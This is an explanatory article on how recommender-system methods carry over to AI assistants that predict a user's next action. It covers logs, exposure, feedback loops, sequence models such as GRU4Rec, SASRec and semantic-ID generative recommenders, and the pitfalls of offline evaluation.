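# Recommender Systems as a Model for AI Assistants That Predict a User's Next Action

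## What recommenders and assistants predict from behaviour logs

A recommender system is software that narrows a large stock of products, films, songs or articles to the few that a particular person is likely to want. Online shops have used such systems since the 1990s, and streaming services and news sites adopted them later. Much of the work behind these systems is using what a person has clicked, played or bought so far to predict what they will choose next.

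AI assistants, which run on large language models, now make a similar prediction. A code editor proposes the programmer's next edit. A personal assistant sends a morning briefing with the tasks it has picked for the day. Some companies also retrain their assistants on how users respond, as recommender operators have long done.

It is unclear how much of what people have learned about recommenders applies to assistants. Engineers may be able to reuse the models and tests, but assistants may also share a problem with recommenders. A recommender that learns from clicks can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, and an assistant that learns from accepted suggestions and return visits might do the same.

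### A log of three mornings

An invented example will help to fix the terms. A worker starts every day by opening mail and then the calendar. After that the worker opens either a news site or a report that is due. Without any assistant, the worker opens the news site on half of mornings and the report on the other half. Asked about it, the worker says that the report is what they want to work on. Here are three mornings, on the last of which an assistant has begun to show suggestions:

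| Morning | What the worker opened | What the assistant showed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | mail 9:01, calendar 9:10, report 9:14 | nothing |
| Tuesday | mail 8:58, calendar 9:06, news site 9:09 | nothing |
| Wednesday | mail 9:03, calendar 9:11, news site 9:12 | a card linking to the news site, 9:11 |

This is an interaction log, a time-ordered record of what a user did and, ideally, of what the system showed. *A Survey on Session-based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) represents each interaction as a triple ⟨u, v, a⟩ of a user, an item and an action, so the last interaction on Monday is ⟨worker, report, open⟩. If the service does not know who the user is, the triple becomes ⟨v, a⟩. If there is also only one kind of action, only ⟨v⟩ is left, and Monday becomes the list "mail, calendar, report".

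None of these forms includes the table's last column, which records exposure (what the system showed the user, whether or not the user acted on it). Without it, Wednesday looks just like Tuesday, although the worker went to the news site unprompted on Tuesday and a minute after a card appeared on Wednesday.

Each row is also a session, a run of interactions that counts as one visit or activity and usually ends with a gap in time. Overnight gaps make the sessions here easy to separate, but other gaps are less clear. If the worker reads the news at nine and turns to the report after lunch, a rule that closes a session after thirty idle minutes will put the two in separate sessions, and the morning will look like one on which the worker wrote no report.

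Opening the news site is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that developers read as a sign of preference. The worker's remark about the report is a stated preference, which the log does not record. Suppose a model trains on twenty unassisted mornings. After "mail, calendar", the worker opens the news site on ten of them and the report on the other ten. The model should then give each a probability of 0.5. A more capable model cannot improve on that unless the log contains something that distinguishes the two kinds of morning, such as the day of the week. The 0.5 forecast is correct, but it does not show which of the two the worker would rather have done.

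A product needs a policy as well as a forecast. The policy is the rule, here a trained model, that determines what the system shows or does in each situation. "After the calendar, show a card for the likeliest item" is a policy, and so is "show nothing". The reward is the number that training tries to raise. When the forecast is fifty-fifty, the choice of card depends on the reward. If the developers award a point for every tap on a card, and the worker taps news cards more readily, training will favour the news. If they award a point for each page of the report that the worker finishes, training will probably favour the report. Taps are one measure of engagement, which is how much people use a product. Other measures include clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits.

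Suppose the assistant shows the news card every morning for twenty mornings, and the worker opens the news site on fourteen of them instead of ten. A model trained on those mornings will estimate a 0.7 probability that the worker opens the news site. That estimate is accurate for a worker who sees the card, but developers who left out exposure to the card will mistake it for the worker's taste, and the higher estimate will give the policy a stronger basis for showing the card. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes user behaviour and that behaviour then trains the system.

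### Long histories and short visits

Recommender researchers work on two versions of the problem, which differ in how much of the past the model gets. In sequential recommendation, the model gets a long history of one user. In session-based recommendation, it gets mainly the current visit, which is short and often anonymous, either because the service doesn't record users' identities for privacy reasons or because the user hasn't logged in. At 9:11 on Wednesday, the simplest kind of session-based model would have only "mail, calendar" as input. A sequential model would also have every earlier morning, and could learn, for example, that the worker tends to alternate.

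Wang and colleagues formally distinguish sessions from sequences a little differently, and their survey criticises the field for confusing the two. They define a session as a list of interactions with a clear boundary, which may or may not be in order. The products in a shopping basket form a session because one person bought them on one visit, whichever went in first. A sequence always has an order, and the model learns what tends to follow what. Session data is often anonymous, but under this definition a session-based system can know who the user is and draw on that user's earlier sessions.

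A longer history does not always improve predictions, because users' tastes drift and their recent choices often matter more than older ones. According to the survey, many older recommenders treat all of a user's past interactions as equally relevant to what the user wants now.

Assistants can resemble either session-based or sequential recommenders. Qwen Code's *Followup Suggestions*, the documentation for a feature of a coding agent, describes a predictor that works from the current conversation, and only after the model has taken at least two turns in it. This is close to the session-based setting. Memory moves an assistant towards the sequential one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), an optional feature called Computer History, which is off by default, lets ChatGPT refer back to a user's activity in selected apps and websites on a Mac. The feature records interaction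 events and takes no screenshots, so its record is close to a standard interaction log.

Assistants mostly lack the catalogue. In the survey's notation, V is the set of all items, and next-item prediction means ranking them by how likely the user is to choose each one next. For the worker, V has four members, but an assistant could also suggest "draft the summary table for the report", which is not in V. Next-action prediction is the wider task of predicting what a user will do next when there may be no fixed list of possible actions.

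The survey also separates predicting the next interaction from predicting the rest of a session, and in 2020 it found no published work on the second task. An assistant that lists all the steps left in a task is attempting something close to predicting the rest of a session.

### Predicting an action and choosing what to show

In code editors, Cursor's Tab feature and GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions predict the next change a programmer will make to a file. Coding agents, which do programming work from typed instructions, predict the next instruction. After fixing a bug, for example, Qwen Code might show "run the tests" in dimmed text. The documentation of ClaudeCode, a third-party programming library, describes a "predicted next user prompt" that Anthropic's Claude command-line tool can send after each turn.

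The proactive assistants of 2025 and 2026 start from the other end, by contacting the user first:

- ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced that September, researched topics overnight from a user's chats, memory and feedback and presented them as cards the next day, until OpenAI began closing it in June 2026 and moved such updates into scheduled tasks.
- Muse, from September 2026, is a personal agent that, in the words of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".
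- Dots, which OpenAI launched later the same month, are always-on agents that can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete next steps, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports.
- Claude Duet, from October 2026, briefs the user every morning, drafts next steps and then stays quiet until something needs the user, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*.

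The editors and coding agents predict an action. Pulse chose something to bring to the user's attention. Muse, Dots and Duet also do this, and can then carry out the task, with the user's approval for sensitive steps.

A coding agent's prediction of the next prompt is right if it matches what the user types a moment later, which anyone with the log can check. That test doesn't suit an example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, in which a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The suggestion is valuable largely because the user was probably not going to check the price, so a good forecast of the user's behaviour would not have produced it.

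Even assistants that predict a user's next action filter their predictions before showing them. Qwen Code removes evaluative remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good", though a satisfied user may well type them. The developers want to suggest a useful next step, and they use likelihood as a proxy for usefulness.

Of these products, Pulse was the most like an ordinary recommender. It offered a daily set of cards, each of which users could rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll". The main difference was that Pulse wrote its items for one reader instead of picking them from a shared catalogue. Muse also has a feed.

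### Three uses of one log

A company that says its assistant learns from its users can mean several different things. The assistant might read the worker's log just before writing the morning briefing, and so mention the report. This is personalising an output, which changes the model's input but not the model itself. A service might use the same log to decide which article or advertisement to show the worker, which is targeting. Or the company might tune the model, which means running a training process over this log and many others to change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour.

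A typical recommender operator targets content with a model and regularly retrains that model on the resulting clicks, so the difference between targeting and training is easy to miss. Assistant companies treat personalization, model training and ad targeting separately, at least in their published terms. Muse remembers what matters to a person and uses it to make unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the person saved on Instagram. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse does not share conversations with Meta's ad systems, and people can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. OpenAI makes the same distinctions for health data in its release notes. ChatGPT can use connected medical records to answer a question, but OpenAI does not use them to train its foundation models or to target ads. For ordinary chats, ChatGPT has separate settings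 for memory and model improvement.

These are statements about what a company allows itself to do. An opt-out from training implies that the company may train on the data by default, but it doesn't show which behaviour the training rewards or whether tapping a suggestion has any effect on that training.

Descriptions of how assistants use feedback are sometimes loose enough to cover both storing it for one user and training a model on it. OpenAI wrote that Pulse "remembers your feedback for next time and improves as it learns from real use". If the system stores a thumbs-down as a note, it changes the next day's cards for that user only, and the user can undo the effect by deleting the note. If the same thumbs-down is used in training, it can change the model for everybody, and deleting the note afterwards does not reverse the change to the weights.

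Memory alone can still create a similar cycle within one account. The assistant notes that the worker reads the news, so it leads the briefing with news, and the worker reads more of it. This is not a feedback loop in the sense above because no training has taken place, but it may feel much the same to the worker.

Assistants also contain ordinary recommenders. In August 2026 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT ranks plugins, the add-ons that connect it to other services. The new ranking uses behaviour logs to favour the plugins that people keep using after installation, listing them first.

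### Methods, tests and objectives

Whether the recommender is a good model for the assistant is really three questions, and the answers could differ.

A sequential recommender reads a list of items and assigns a probability to each possible next item, and a language model does the same with pieces of text. It is not obvious whether the recommender's prediction methods carry over to an assistant, which has no catalogue of possible next actions.

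A standard test of a recommender hides the last item in each session and checks how highly the model ranked it. This test is easier to apply to some of an assistant's predictions than to others. It is easy to run for the worker, and a model that picks one item each morning will be right about half the time. It is harder when the hidden action is a sentence that the user could have phrased in a dozen ways, and harder still for the cheaper television, where there is no hidden action to find.

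Whether the objectives and feedback loops recur depends little on the other two questions. A feedback loop can form with any kind of model, as long as the system shows something, a user responds, and developers retrain the model on the response. An assistant could copy a recommender's design in every detail and still have no loop if nobody retrained it on data from its own users.

Companies have a commercial motive to seek engagement. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes a race for a place in users' daily routines. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) argues that unprompted messages are what keep people using an assistant after they have tried their first idea, but that too many will lead people to turn it off. OpenAI presented Pulse as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling", and each day's cards expired unless the user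 saved them or asked a follow-up question. The commercial motive is weak evidence about training, because a company can want daily use and still train its model on something else, such as whether the user's task got done.

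## Training a model to predict the next item

To build a next-item predictor, developers split the log into sessions and give each item an identifier. The model represents each item as a vector, combines the vectors in a session into one, and scores every item in the catalogue against the combined vector. Training adjusts the item vectors until the items people actually chose score highest. Published models differ mainly in how they combine the vectors and, more recently, in what they use as identifiers.

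### From a log to a score

After cutting the log at the idle gaps, developers usually discard some sessions. In *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues used about six months of clicks from an online shop. They dropped sessions with only one click, which have no next click to predict, and kept almost 8 million sessions covering 37,483 items. From a video service's log, they also removed very long sessions, which probably came from bots.

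Models of long histories do not cut each history into shorter pieces. In *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, Kang and McAuley (2018) sorted each user's reviews or ratings by time and counted every one as an interaction, whether or not the user had liked the item. They discarded users and items with fewer than five actions. Dropping rare items matters little for a film site, but in an assistant's log the same rule would delete any command used fewer than five times, and the model could never suggest it.

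Each remaining item gets an arbitrary number, say 1 for mail and 2 for calendar. That number points to a row in a table that holds the item's vector, a list of perhaps 50 numbers that start out random. Training adjusts these numbers, and items that people choose in similar circumstances tend to end up with similar vectors. A big service needs a very large table. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, calculate that ten billion items with 512 numbers each would take up 60 terabytes during training.

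An encoder then turns the vectors of the session so far into a single vector, h. The model scores an item by multiplying h and the item's vector number by number and adding up the results (the dot product).

### The softmax and the loss

Suppose the catalogue has three items (the calendar, the news site and the report) and each vector has two numbers. The encoder has processed the worker's morning so far and produced h = (2, 1).

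| Item | Item vector | Score r | exp(r) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calendar | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| news site | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| report | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The last column comes from the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

Here the sum at the bottom is 11.11, so the news site gets 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67.

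The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item the user chose:

L = −ln p(chosen item)

If the worker opened the news site, the loss is 0.41. If the worker opened the report, it is 1.41, because the model gave the report a lower probability. Training lowers this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the item's probability, minus 1 if the item was chosen. If the worker chose the report, the slopes are +0.09 for the calendar, +0.67 for the news site and −0.76 for the report. Subtracting each slope from its score gives new scores of −0.09, 1.33 and 1.76. The report's probability rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the vectors and the encoder's weights instead of the scores.

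Training to reduce the loss over many examples moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the log. The worker's twenty unassisted mornings split evenly between the news site and the report. On those mornings, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives the news site 0.7 and the report 0.3 has an average loss of 0.78, so training would move both probabilities back to 0.5.

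### Markov chains and nearest neighbours

The simplest predictors need no encoder. A first-order Markov chain uses only the last item and counts how often each item followed it. The news site followed "calendar" in 10 of 20 cases, so its probability is 0.5.

Counting becomes unreliable when the chain uses more of the previous items. The 37,483 items in the shop log form about 1.4 billion possible ordered pairs. Most of these pairs never occur, and an even smaller share of the possible triples do. Factorized Markov chains replace the table of counts with two vectors per item, one for its role as the last item and one for its role as the next. The score of item j after item i is the dot product of i's "last" vector and j's "next" vector, so the model can score a pair that nobody has ever clicked. A personalised version adds a vector for the user.

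Nearest-neighbour methods look for similar items or similar sessions. In the item version that Hidasi and colleagues used as a baseline, the similarity of two items is the number of sessions containing both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of sessions containing each. In the three mornings of the worker's log, the calendar appears three times, the news site twice and the report once. The calendar's similarity to the news site is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82, and to the report 1/√(3 × 1) = 0.58. Its similarity to mail is 1, so after the calendar the method would suggest mail first, which the worker has just left. The formula ignores order, but this is less of a problem in a shop, where people compare similar products in any order.

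The session version compares the whole current session with past sessions and recommends items from similar ones. *News Session-Based Recommendations using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes such simple methods as usually competitive in accuracy and needing little computation to keep up to date. The survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (2017) cites a comparison in which a simple neighbourhood method matched the accuracy of GRU4Rec, then the best-known neural network for sessions.

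### GRU4Rec

GRU4Rec is the model that Hidasi and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it keeps a running summary of the session, the hidden state h, and updates it after every click. Its building block is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. For a click x and an old state h, the unit computes

z = σ(W₁x + U₁h)

r = σ(W₂x + U₂h)

ĥ = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h))

new h = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ ĥ

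The W's and U's are tables of learned weights, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate state ĥ. The update gate z then mixes the old state with the candidate. Where z is 0.2, the new value is 80% old state and 20% candidate. When a session ends, the network sets the state back to zero. The click x is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the clicked item's place, so multiplying it by W₃ picks out one column of W₃, which is in effect the item's vector.

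Sessions range from two clicks to several hundred. Hidasi and colleagues therefore trained on many sessions in parallel, taking the first click of each, then the second, and replacing each session with a new one when it ended.

Scoring all 37,483 items after each of 31.6 million clicks would have been too slow, so the network scored only the right answer and a few wrong ones, which were the right answers for other sessions in the same batch. Popular items appear more often among these wrong answers. Hidasi and colleagues thought this was right because someone who did not click on an obscure product probably never knew about it, but is more likely to have seen a famous one and passed it over.

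They also tried different losses. Cross-entropy was unstable in their set-up, where only 10 of 100 randomly chosen configurations for the shop log trained without numerical failure. They preferred losses that compare the chosen item with each wrong one in turn. One of these, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), averages −ln σ(r_chosen − r_wrong) over the wrong items. In the three-item example, with the report chosen, the differences are −1 (against the news site) and +1 (against the calendar), and the loss is 0.81. BPR depends only on the gaps between scores and does not directly give a probability, so an assistant that shows a suggestion only when it is, say, 80% sure would need a further step to get one. *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018) reports that a later family of losses from the same line of work improved GRU4Rec considerably.

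In the original test, item-based nearest neighbours included the next click in their top 20 suggestions in 51% of cases on the shop log, while the best GRU4Rec model did so in 63%. On the video log, the figures were 55% and 66%. A single GRU layer worked better than several, perhaps because sessions are short.

### SASRec and BERT4Rec

A recurrent network has to carry all its information about the first click through every later update. Self-attention, the mechanism inside the Transformer networks that language models use, lets each position in the sequence draw directly on every other. Kang and McAuley applied self-attention to recommendation in 2018 with their model SASRec.

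SASRec starts by adding a learned position vector to each item vector, because attention alone doesn't account for order. It then computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the other position's value gets. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. After two such layers, each with a small neural network on top, the output at the last position is h.

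The training sequence for Monday is "mail, calendar, report". The model gets "mail, calendar" as input and must output "calendar, report", which is the same sequence shifted by one. Without further precautions it could cheat, since the position for mail could attend to the calendar, which is its own correct answer. A causal mask prevents this by setting to zero every weight that runs from a position to a later one:

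| Position | May draw on | Must predict |
|---|---|---|
| mail | mail | calendar |
| calendar | mail, calendar | report |

One pass through the network therefore gives a prediction at every position, and the model can learn from all of them at once. In training, SASRec raised the score of the chosen item at each position and lowered the score of one random item the user had never chosen, so like GRU4Rec, it did not score the full catalogue.

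On four public logs, SASRec's hit rate averaged 6.9% higher than the strongest competing method's. Kang and McAuley also showed that SASRec includes some older methods as special cases. Removing the attention layers and position vectors, and giving each item separate input and output vectors, turns it into a factorized Markov chain. Giving all past items equal weight turns it into an item-similarity model. This fits the attention patterns in the trained networks, which focused on the most recent items when users had short histories and extended further back when they had long ones. On the sparsest log, which covered beauty products and had about eight actions per user, the model did slightly better without position vectors, so the order of purchases apparently added little useful information.

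*BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argued that reading strictly left to right is too rigid for behaviour, because the order in which people do things often doesn't matter. The model, from Alibaba, has no causal mask. In training, it fills in randomly blanked items using the items on both sides, so it might get "mail, blank, report" and have to recover "calendar". To predict the next item, it gets the history with a blank at the end. Since this differs from most of its training, Sun and colleagues added some training examples in which only the last item is blank. The best share of items to hide ranged from 20% for long film histories to 60% for short histories of beauty products.

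When ranking the right item against 100 wrong ones on the beauty log, BERT4Rec put it in the top ten in 30% of cases and SASRec in 27%. But *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that this lead was not consistent across later publications and that BERT4Rec must be trained long enough to reach its best results. SASRec has a practical advantage for a live assistant because its training matches the task exactly. At 9:11, the assistant has no actions after the calendar to use in its prediction.

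### Generative recommenders

Until 2024, the largest services mostly used systems that retrieved candidates in one stage and ranked them in a second. The ranking network took in thousands of features, many of them built by hand, such as how often the user had clicked on items about a topic. Zhai and colleagues at Meta replaced these features with the raw sequence of events, using an architecture called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit).

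HSTU's input for ranking alternates between what the system showed and what the user did, as in "news card, tapped, report card, ignored". To rank a new candidate, the system adds it to the end of this sequence and the model predicts the user's action. To retrieve candidates, the model predicts the next item, but only items that got a positive response count as right answers. Including the responses in the ranker's input lowered its error. On the main consumption task, the full model had an error of 0.765, against 0.790 for a version given only the items people had engaged with. Zhai and colleagues regard a difference of 0.001 as significant.

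HSTU also changes the attention calculation. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so one relevant video in the history and fifty equally relevant ones can produce much the same average. HSTU leaves out this normalization to preserve the strength of an interest. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new system, the HSTU ranker raised the main engagement measure by 12.4%. The largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters.

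HSTU still gives each item an arbitrary number. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed replacing that number with a semantic ID, a short code that reflects what the item is. In the paper's system, TIGER, a language model turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and another network compresses that vector to 32 numbers. TIGER then rounds off the compressed vector in stages, where each stage after the first encodes the error left by the one before.

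The procedure is easier to follow with one number than with 32. Take an item at 7.4:

1. The first codebook offers 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, the second entry, and 2.4 is left over.
2. The second codebook offers −2, 0 and 2. The nearest is 2, the third entry, and 0.4 is left over.
3. The third codebook offers −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The nearest is 0.5, again the third entry.

The item's code is (2, 3, 3). An item at 7.1 would get (2, 3, 2), so the two codes share their first two numbers. Each of TIGER's codebooks has 256 learned entries. In an analysis of the beauty products that used smaller codebooks, one value of the first number covered mostly hair products, and the second number divided the broad groups further. If two items have the same code, a fourth number distinguishes them.

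The model then generates the code of the next item one number at a time, much as a language model generates a word in pieces. It needs 1,024 symbols to represent the items, however many there are. It can produce codes that belong to no item, but only 0.1% to 1.6% of the top-ten predictions in tests were invalid, even though there are about 4.3 billion possible codes and the test catalogues had 10,000 to 20,000 items. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) presents an efficient way to restrict generation to permitted codes.

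On the beauty log, TIGER scored 0.032 and SASRec 0.025 on a measure that gives more credit the nearer the right item is to the top. With random codes instead of meaningful ones, TIGER scored 0.021. Generating codes therefore didn't help by itself, and the gain came from similar items sharing parts of their codes. This sharing also lets TIGER suggest products that nobody has bought yet. But some detail is lost, and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites work showing that the rounding substantially changes which items count as an item's closest neighbours.

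Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built its recommender OneRec on the same idea. *OneRec* (February 2025) describes one generative model that replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages. *OneRec Technical Report* (June 2025) explains how the model represents each video. Kuaishou turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images into vectors, trains them so that videos that appeal to the same people have similar vectors, and then converts them into a code of three numbers. An encoder processes the user's history, which can include up to 100,000 videos in compressed form, and a decoder generates the code of the next video. According to the report, OneRec's operating costs are 10.6% of the old pipeline's.

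*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) found that almost 98% of the first version's computation went into encoding the user's history rather than predicting the next video. Kuaishou removed the encoder, cut the computation by 94% and scaled the model to 8 billion parameters. The second version also computes its loss only on the newest video shown. Predicting every video in the history each time a new one arrived would train the model repeatedly on the same transitions. Training once on each user's complete history would avoid this repetition, but the model could learn from what one user did on Friday before predicting what another did on Thursday, which leaks information about the future into training.

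### What large services run in 2025 and 2026

Generative models now handle much of the traffic on some services, but most of the deployments described in 2025 and 2026 combine them with older parts. In June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that in July 2026 generative retrieval supplied 57% of what users saw on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, but separate ranking and re-ranking stages still followed it. *OneLoc* (2025) adapts the approach to local shops and services. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) adds a slower reasoning model to the fast one, and this combination raised revenue in a ten-day test on part of Kuaishou's local-services traffic.

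Elsewhere, companies have often adopted only one component. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but deployed one with 126 million parameters on a music platform. The method converts the trained network to run offline and supply a feature to an existing ranker. According to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (November 2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta all feed semantic IDs into conventional rankers. *TransX Technical Report* (October 2026) compares a new sequence model with an HSTU model already in production. The new model's three deployable versions did well in live tests, but its two fully generative versions stayed offline because of unsolved performance trade-offs.

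| Source | Compared with | Reported change in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec*, February 2025 | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, June 2025 | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | time in app +0.54% and +1.24% (two apps) |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, August 2025 | first OneRec | time in app +0.47% and +0.74% (two apps) |
| *OneLoc*, August 2025 | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | value of local sales +21.0% |
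| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, July 2026 | OneRec with one decoder | usage time per device +0.37% |
| *TransX Technical Report*, October 2026 | production HSTU model | click rate +6.02%, conversions +4.45% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each depends on the product and on how good the old system was. They are probably good evidence that the models change behaviour, because the companies ran randomised tests on real traffic. But every outcome in the table measures engagement or sales. People might stay in the app longer because they found better videos, or only because they found it harder to stop, and the table doesn't show which.

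Some of these models also learn from new data almost immediately. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model for live streams on Kuaishou, a platform with about 400 million users a day. The model trains continuously on a 30-second sliding window of the log, so people's responses to its suggestions can enter its training within about a minute.

### How close this is to training a language model

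Language models train on the same cross-entropy loss, computed on the piece of text that came next. Sun and colleagues describe SASRec as a left-to-right Transformer language model applied to behaviour. Scale also seems to help in a similar way. Zhai and colleagues found that HSTU's accuracy improved predictably with training compute over three orders of magnitude, although the length of the user's history mattered more than the length of the text does for language models.

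The most obvious difference from a language model is that a recommender can only recommend items in its catalogue. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 pieces, but it can join them into a sentence that nobody has written before. A recommender's catalogue may hold billions of items and change by the minute, and a model that uses arbitrary item numbers, such as GRU4Rec, cannot recommend an item that was missing from its training data. Semantic IDs reduce this problem because a new item can share most of its code with items in the training data, but the system still has to look up the finished code in a list of real items. Suggesting an action such as "draft the summary table for the report" still requires a model that can write.

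Recommenders also depend on many people choosing the same item. A film's vector pools the behaviour of everyone who watched it, which is more useful for prediction than a description of the film. When Zhai and colleagues gave their retrieval model only the content of items, it placed the right one in its top 100 in 11.6% of cases, against 36.9% for the full model. Assistants have this advantage only for some actions. Thousands of programmers run the tests after fixing a bug, but when only one worker has a particular report to write, other users' logs contain nothing about it. A language model has at least learned from text what reports and deadlines are. Recommenders have little such shared background, which is why Sun and colleagues trained BERT4Rec from scratch on each dataset.

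Finally, someone using a feed chooses from what is on the screen, whereas a writer can choose any next word. In the video log that Hidasi and colleagues used, recommendations appeared beside every video and influenced what people watched next. As with the worker's news card, developers who train on such a log without a record of what users were shown will mistake some of the recommender's influence for the users' taste.

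### When an assistant's actions form a fixed list

If an assistant only has to predict which app someone will open or which command they will run, the builder can use nearly all of this directly. Sessions, item vectors, the causal mask and the loss need no change in principle. An editor with 300 commands has a tiny catalogue by the standards of recommendation, so the model can score every command at every step and apply the full softmax, without sampled wrong answers, semantic IDs or a separate retrieval stage.

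Training also takes little compute. SASRec reached its best accuracy on a log of a million ratings of 3,416 films in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. A table of transition counts takes even less compute and makes a sensible first version, because the builder can check by hand why it suggested something.

However, one training method from recommendation would work badly for an assistant. SASRec draws its wrong answers from items the user has never chosen. This works for films, because most people have seen only a small fraction of the catalogue. But a programmer may have used nearly every command at some point, which would leave almost no wrong answers to draw from. The model would then never learn to rank "save" below "run tests" at the right moment. Training the model to score the full list of commands avoids this problem.

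Time also matters more for an assistant. SASRec uses the order of events but ignores the time between them, so it cannot distinguish the worker's mail at nine from mail late in the evening. HSTU includes time in its attention weights, and a builder with a simpler model can add the hour as an extra input. Recording each suggestion together with the response to it, as HSTU does, is also worth doing from the first day the assistant shows suggestions.

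The builder also has to decide what counts as an item. Everyone shares the command "open", but "open the quarterly report" includes a file that only one person has. One workable approach is to predict the command with a model trained on all users, then pick the file with a simple rule based on that user's recent files. New commands, which have no history, can start with a vector computed from their description, as TIGER's items do.

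## Testing a predictor on past logs

Developers usually test a next-item predictor offline, by hiding actions in an existing log and checking how highly the model ranks them. The test needs no live users, and anyone with the same log can repeat it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on such tests. Researchers have found several ways these tests go wrong, and most of them would also affect a test of an assistant.

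### Hit rate, reciprocal rank and NDCG

Suppose that after "mail, calendar" a model ranks the worker's four possible actions in the order news site, mail, report, calendar. The worker then opens the report, which the model ranked third, so the rank r is 3. Three measures are common:

- **Hit rate at k** is 1 if r is at most k, and 0 otherwise. The hit rate at 2 is 0 and the hit rate at 3 is 1. When there is only one right answer, recall at k is the same number.
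- **Reciprocal rank** is 1/r, so 0.33. Its average over many predictions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR.
- **NDCG** (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is 1/log₂(r + 1) when there is one right answer. That gives 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5.

Hit rate, MRR and NDCG are all averaged over the whole test, and MRR and NDCG often count anything below the top k as zero. The three measures differ in how quickly credit falls as the right item moves down the list. Moving that item from second place to first doubles its reciprocal rank and multiplies its NDCG by 1.58, but leaves its hit rate at 10 unchanged. Hit rate at 1 is the relevant measure for an assistant that shows a single suggestion, while MRR and NDCG suit a list that people read from the top.

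The choice of metric can change how good a result looks. For the third action on the worker's twenty unassisted mornings, a model that always ranks the news site first and the report second has a hit rate at 1 of 0.5, an MRR of 0.75, an NDCG of 0.82 and a hit rate at 2 of 1, although it cannot predict which of the two the worker will open on a given morning.

### Weak baselines

Whether a hit rate of 60% is good depends on how well a simple method, called a baseline, scores on the same log. Researchers who propose a new model choose the baselines themselves and have little incentive to tune them well.

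Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 papers from four conference series, published between 2015 and 2018, that each proposed a neural network for recommendation. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They then compared those seven networks with simple methods, mostly based on nearest neighbours or short random walks between users and items, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

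One of the seven, Collaborative Memory Networks, had outperformed the methods it was compared with on three datasets in its original paper. In the new comparison, it was never the best method. On one small dataset, it put the right item in its top five in 42% of cases, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded in 54%. The original paper had not included that baseline. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

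These papers were about long-term preferences, but the results for sessions were similar. In 2018, *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* reported that nearest-neighbour methods often matched or significantly outperformed neural networks. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues, 2019) compared twelve methods, six of them neural, under identical conditions. In most configurations, one of the simple methods beat all six networks. Session-based nearest neighbours had been known to be strong competitors since 2017, but only one of the newer neural papers had compared its model with them.

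Sequential rules, one of the simple methods from these comparisons, would suit an assistant. Each time one item follows another in a session, the method adds one point divided by the number of steps from the first to the second. In "mail, calendar, report", the report gets one point as a successor to the calendar and half a point as a successor to mail. Unlike a Markov chain, the method can still learn that the report tends to follow mail when the worker opens something else in between.

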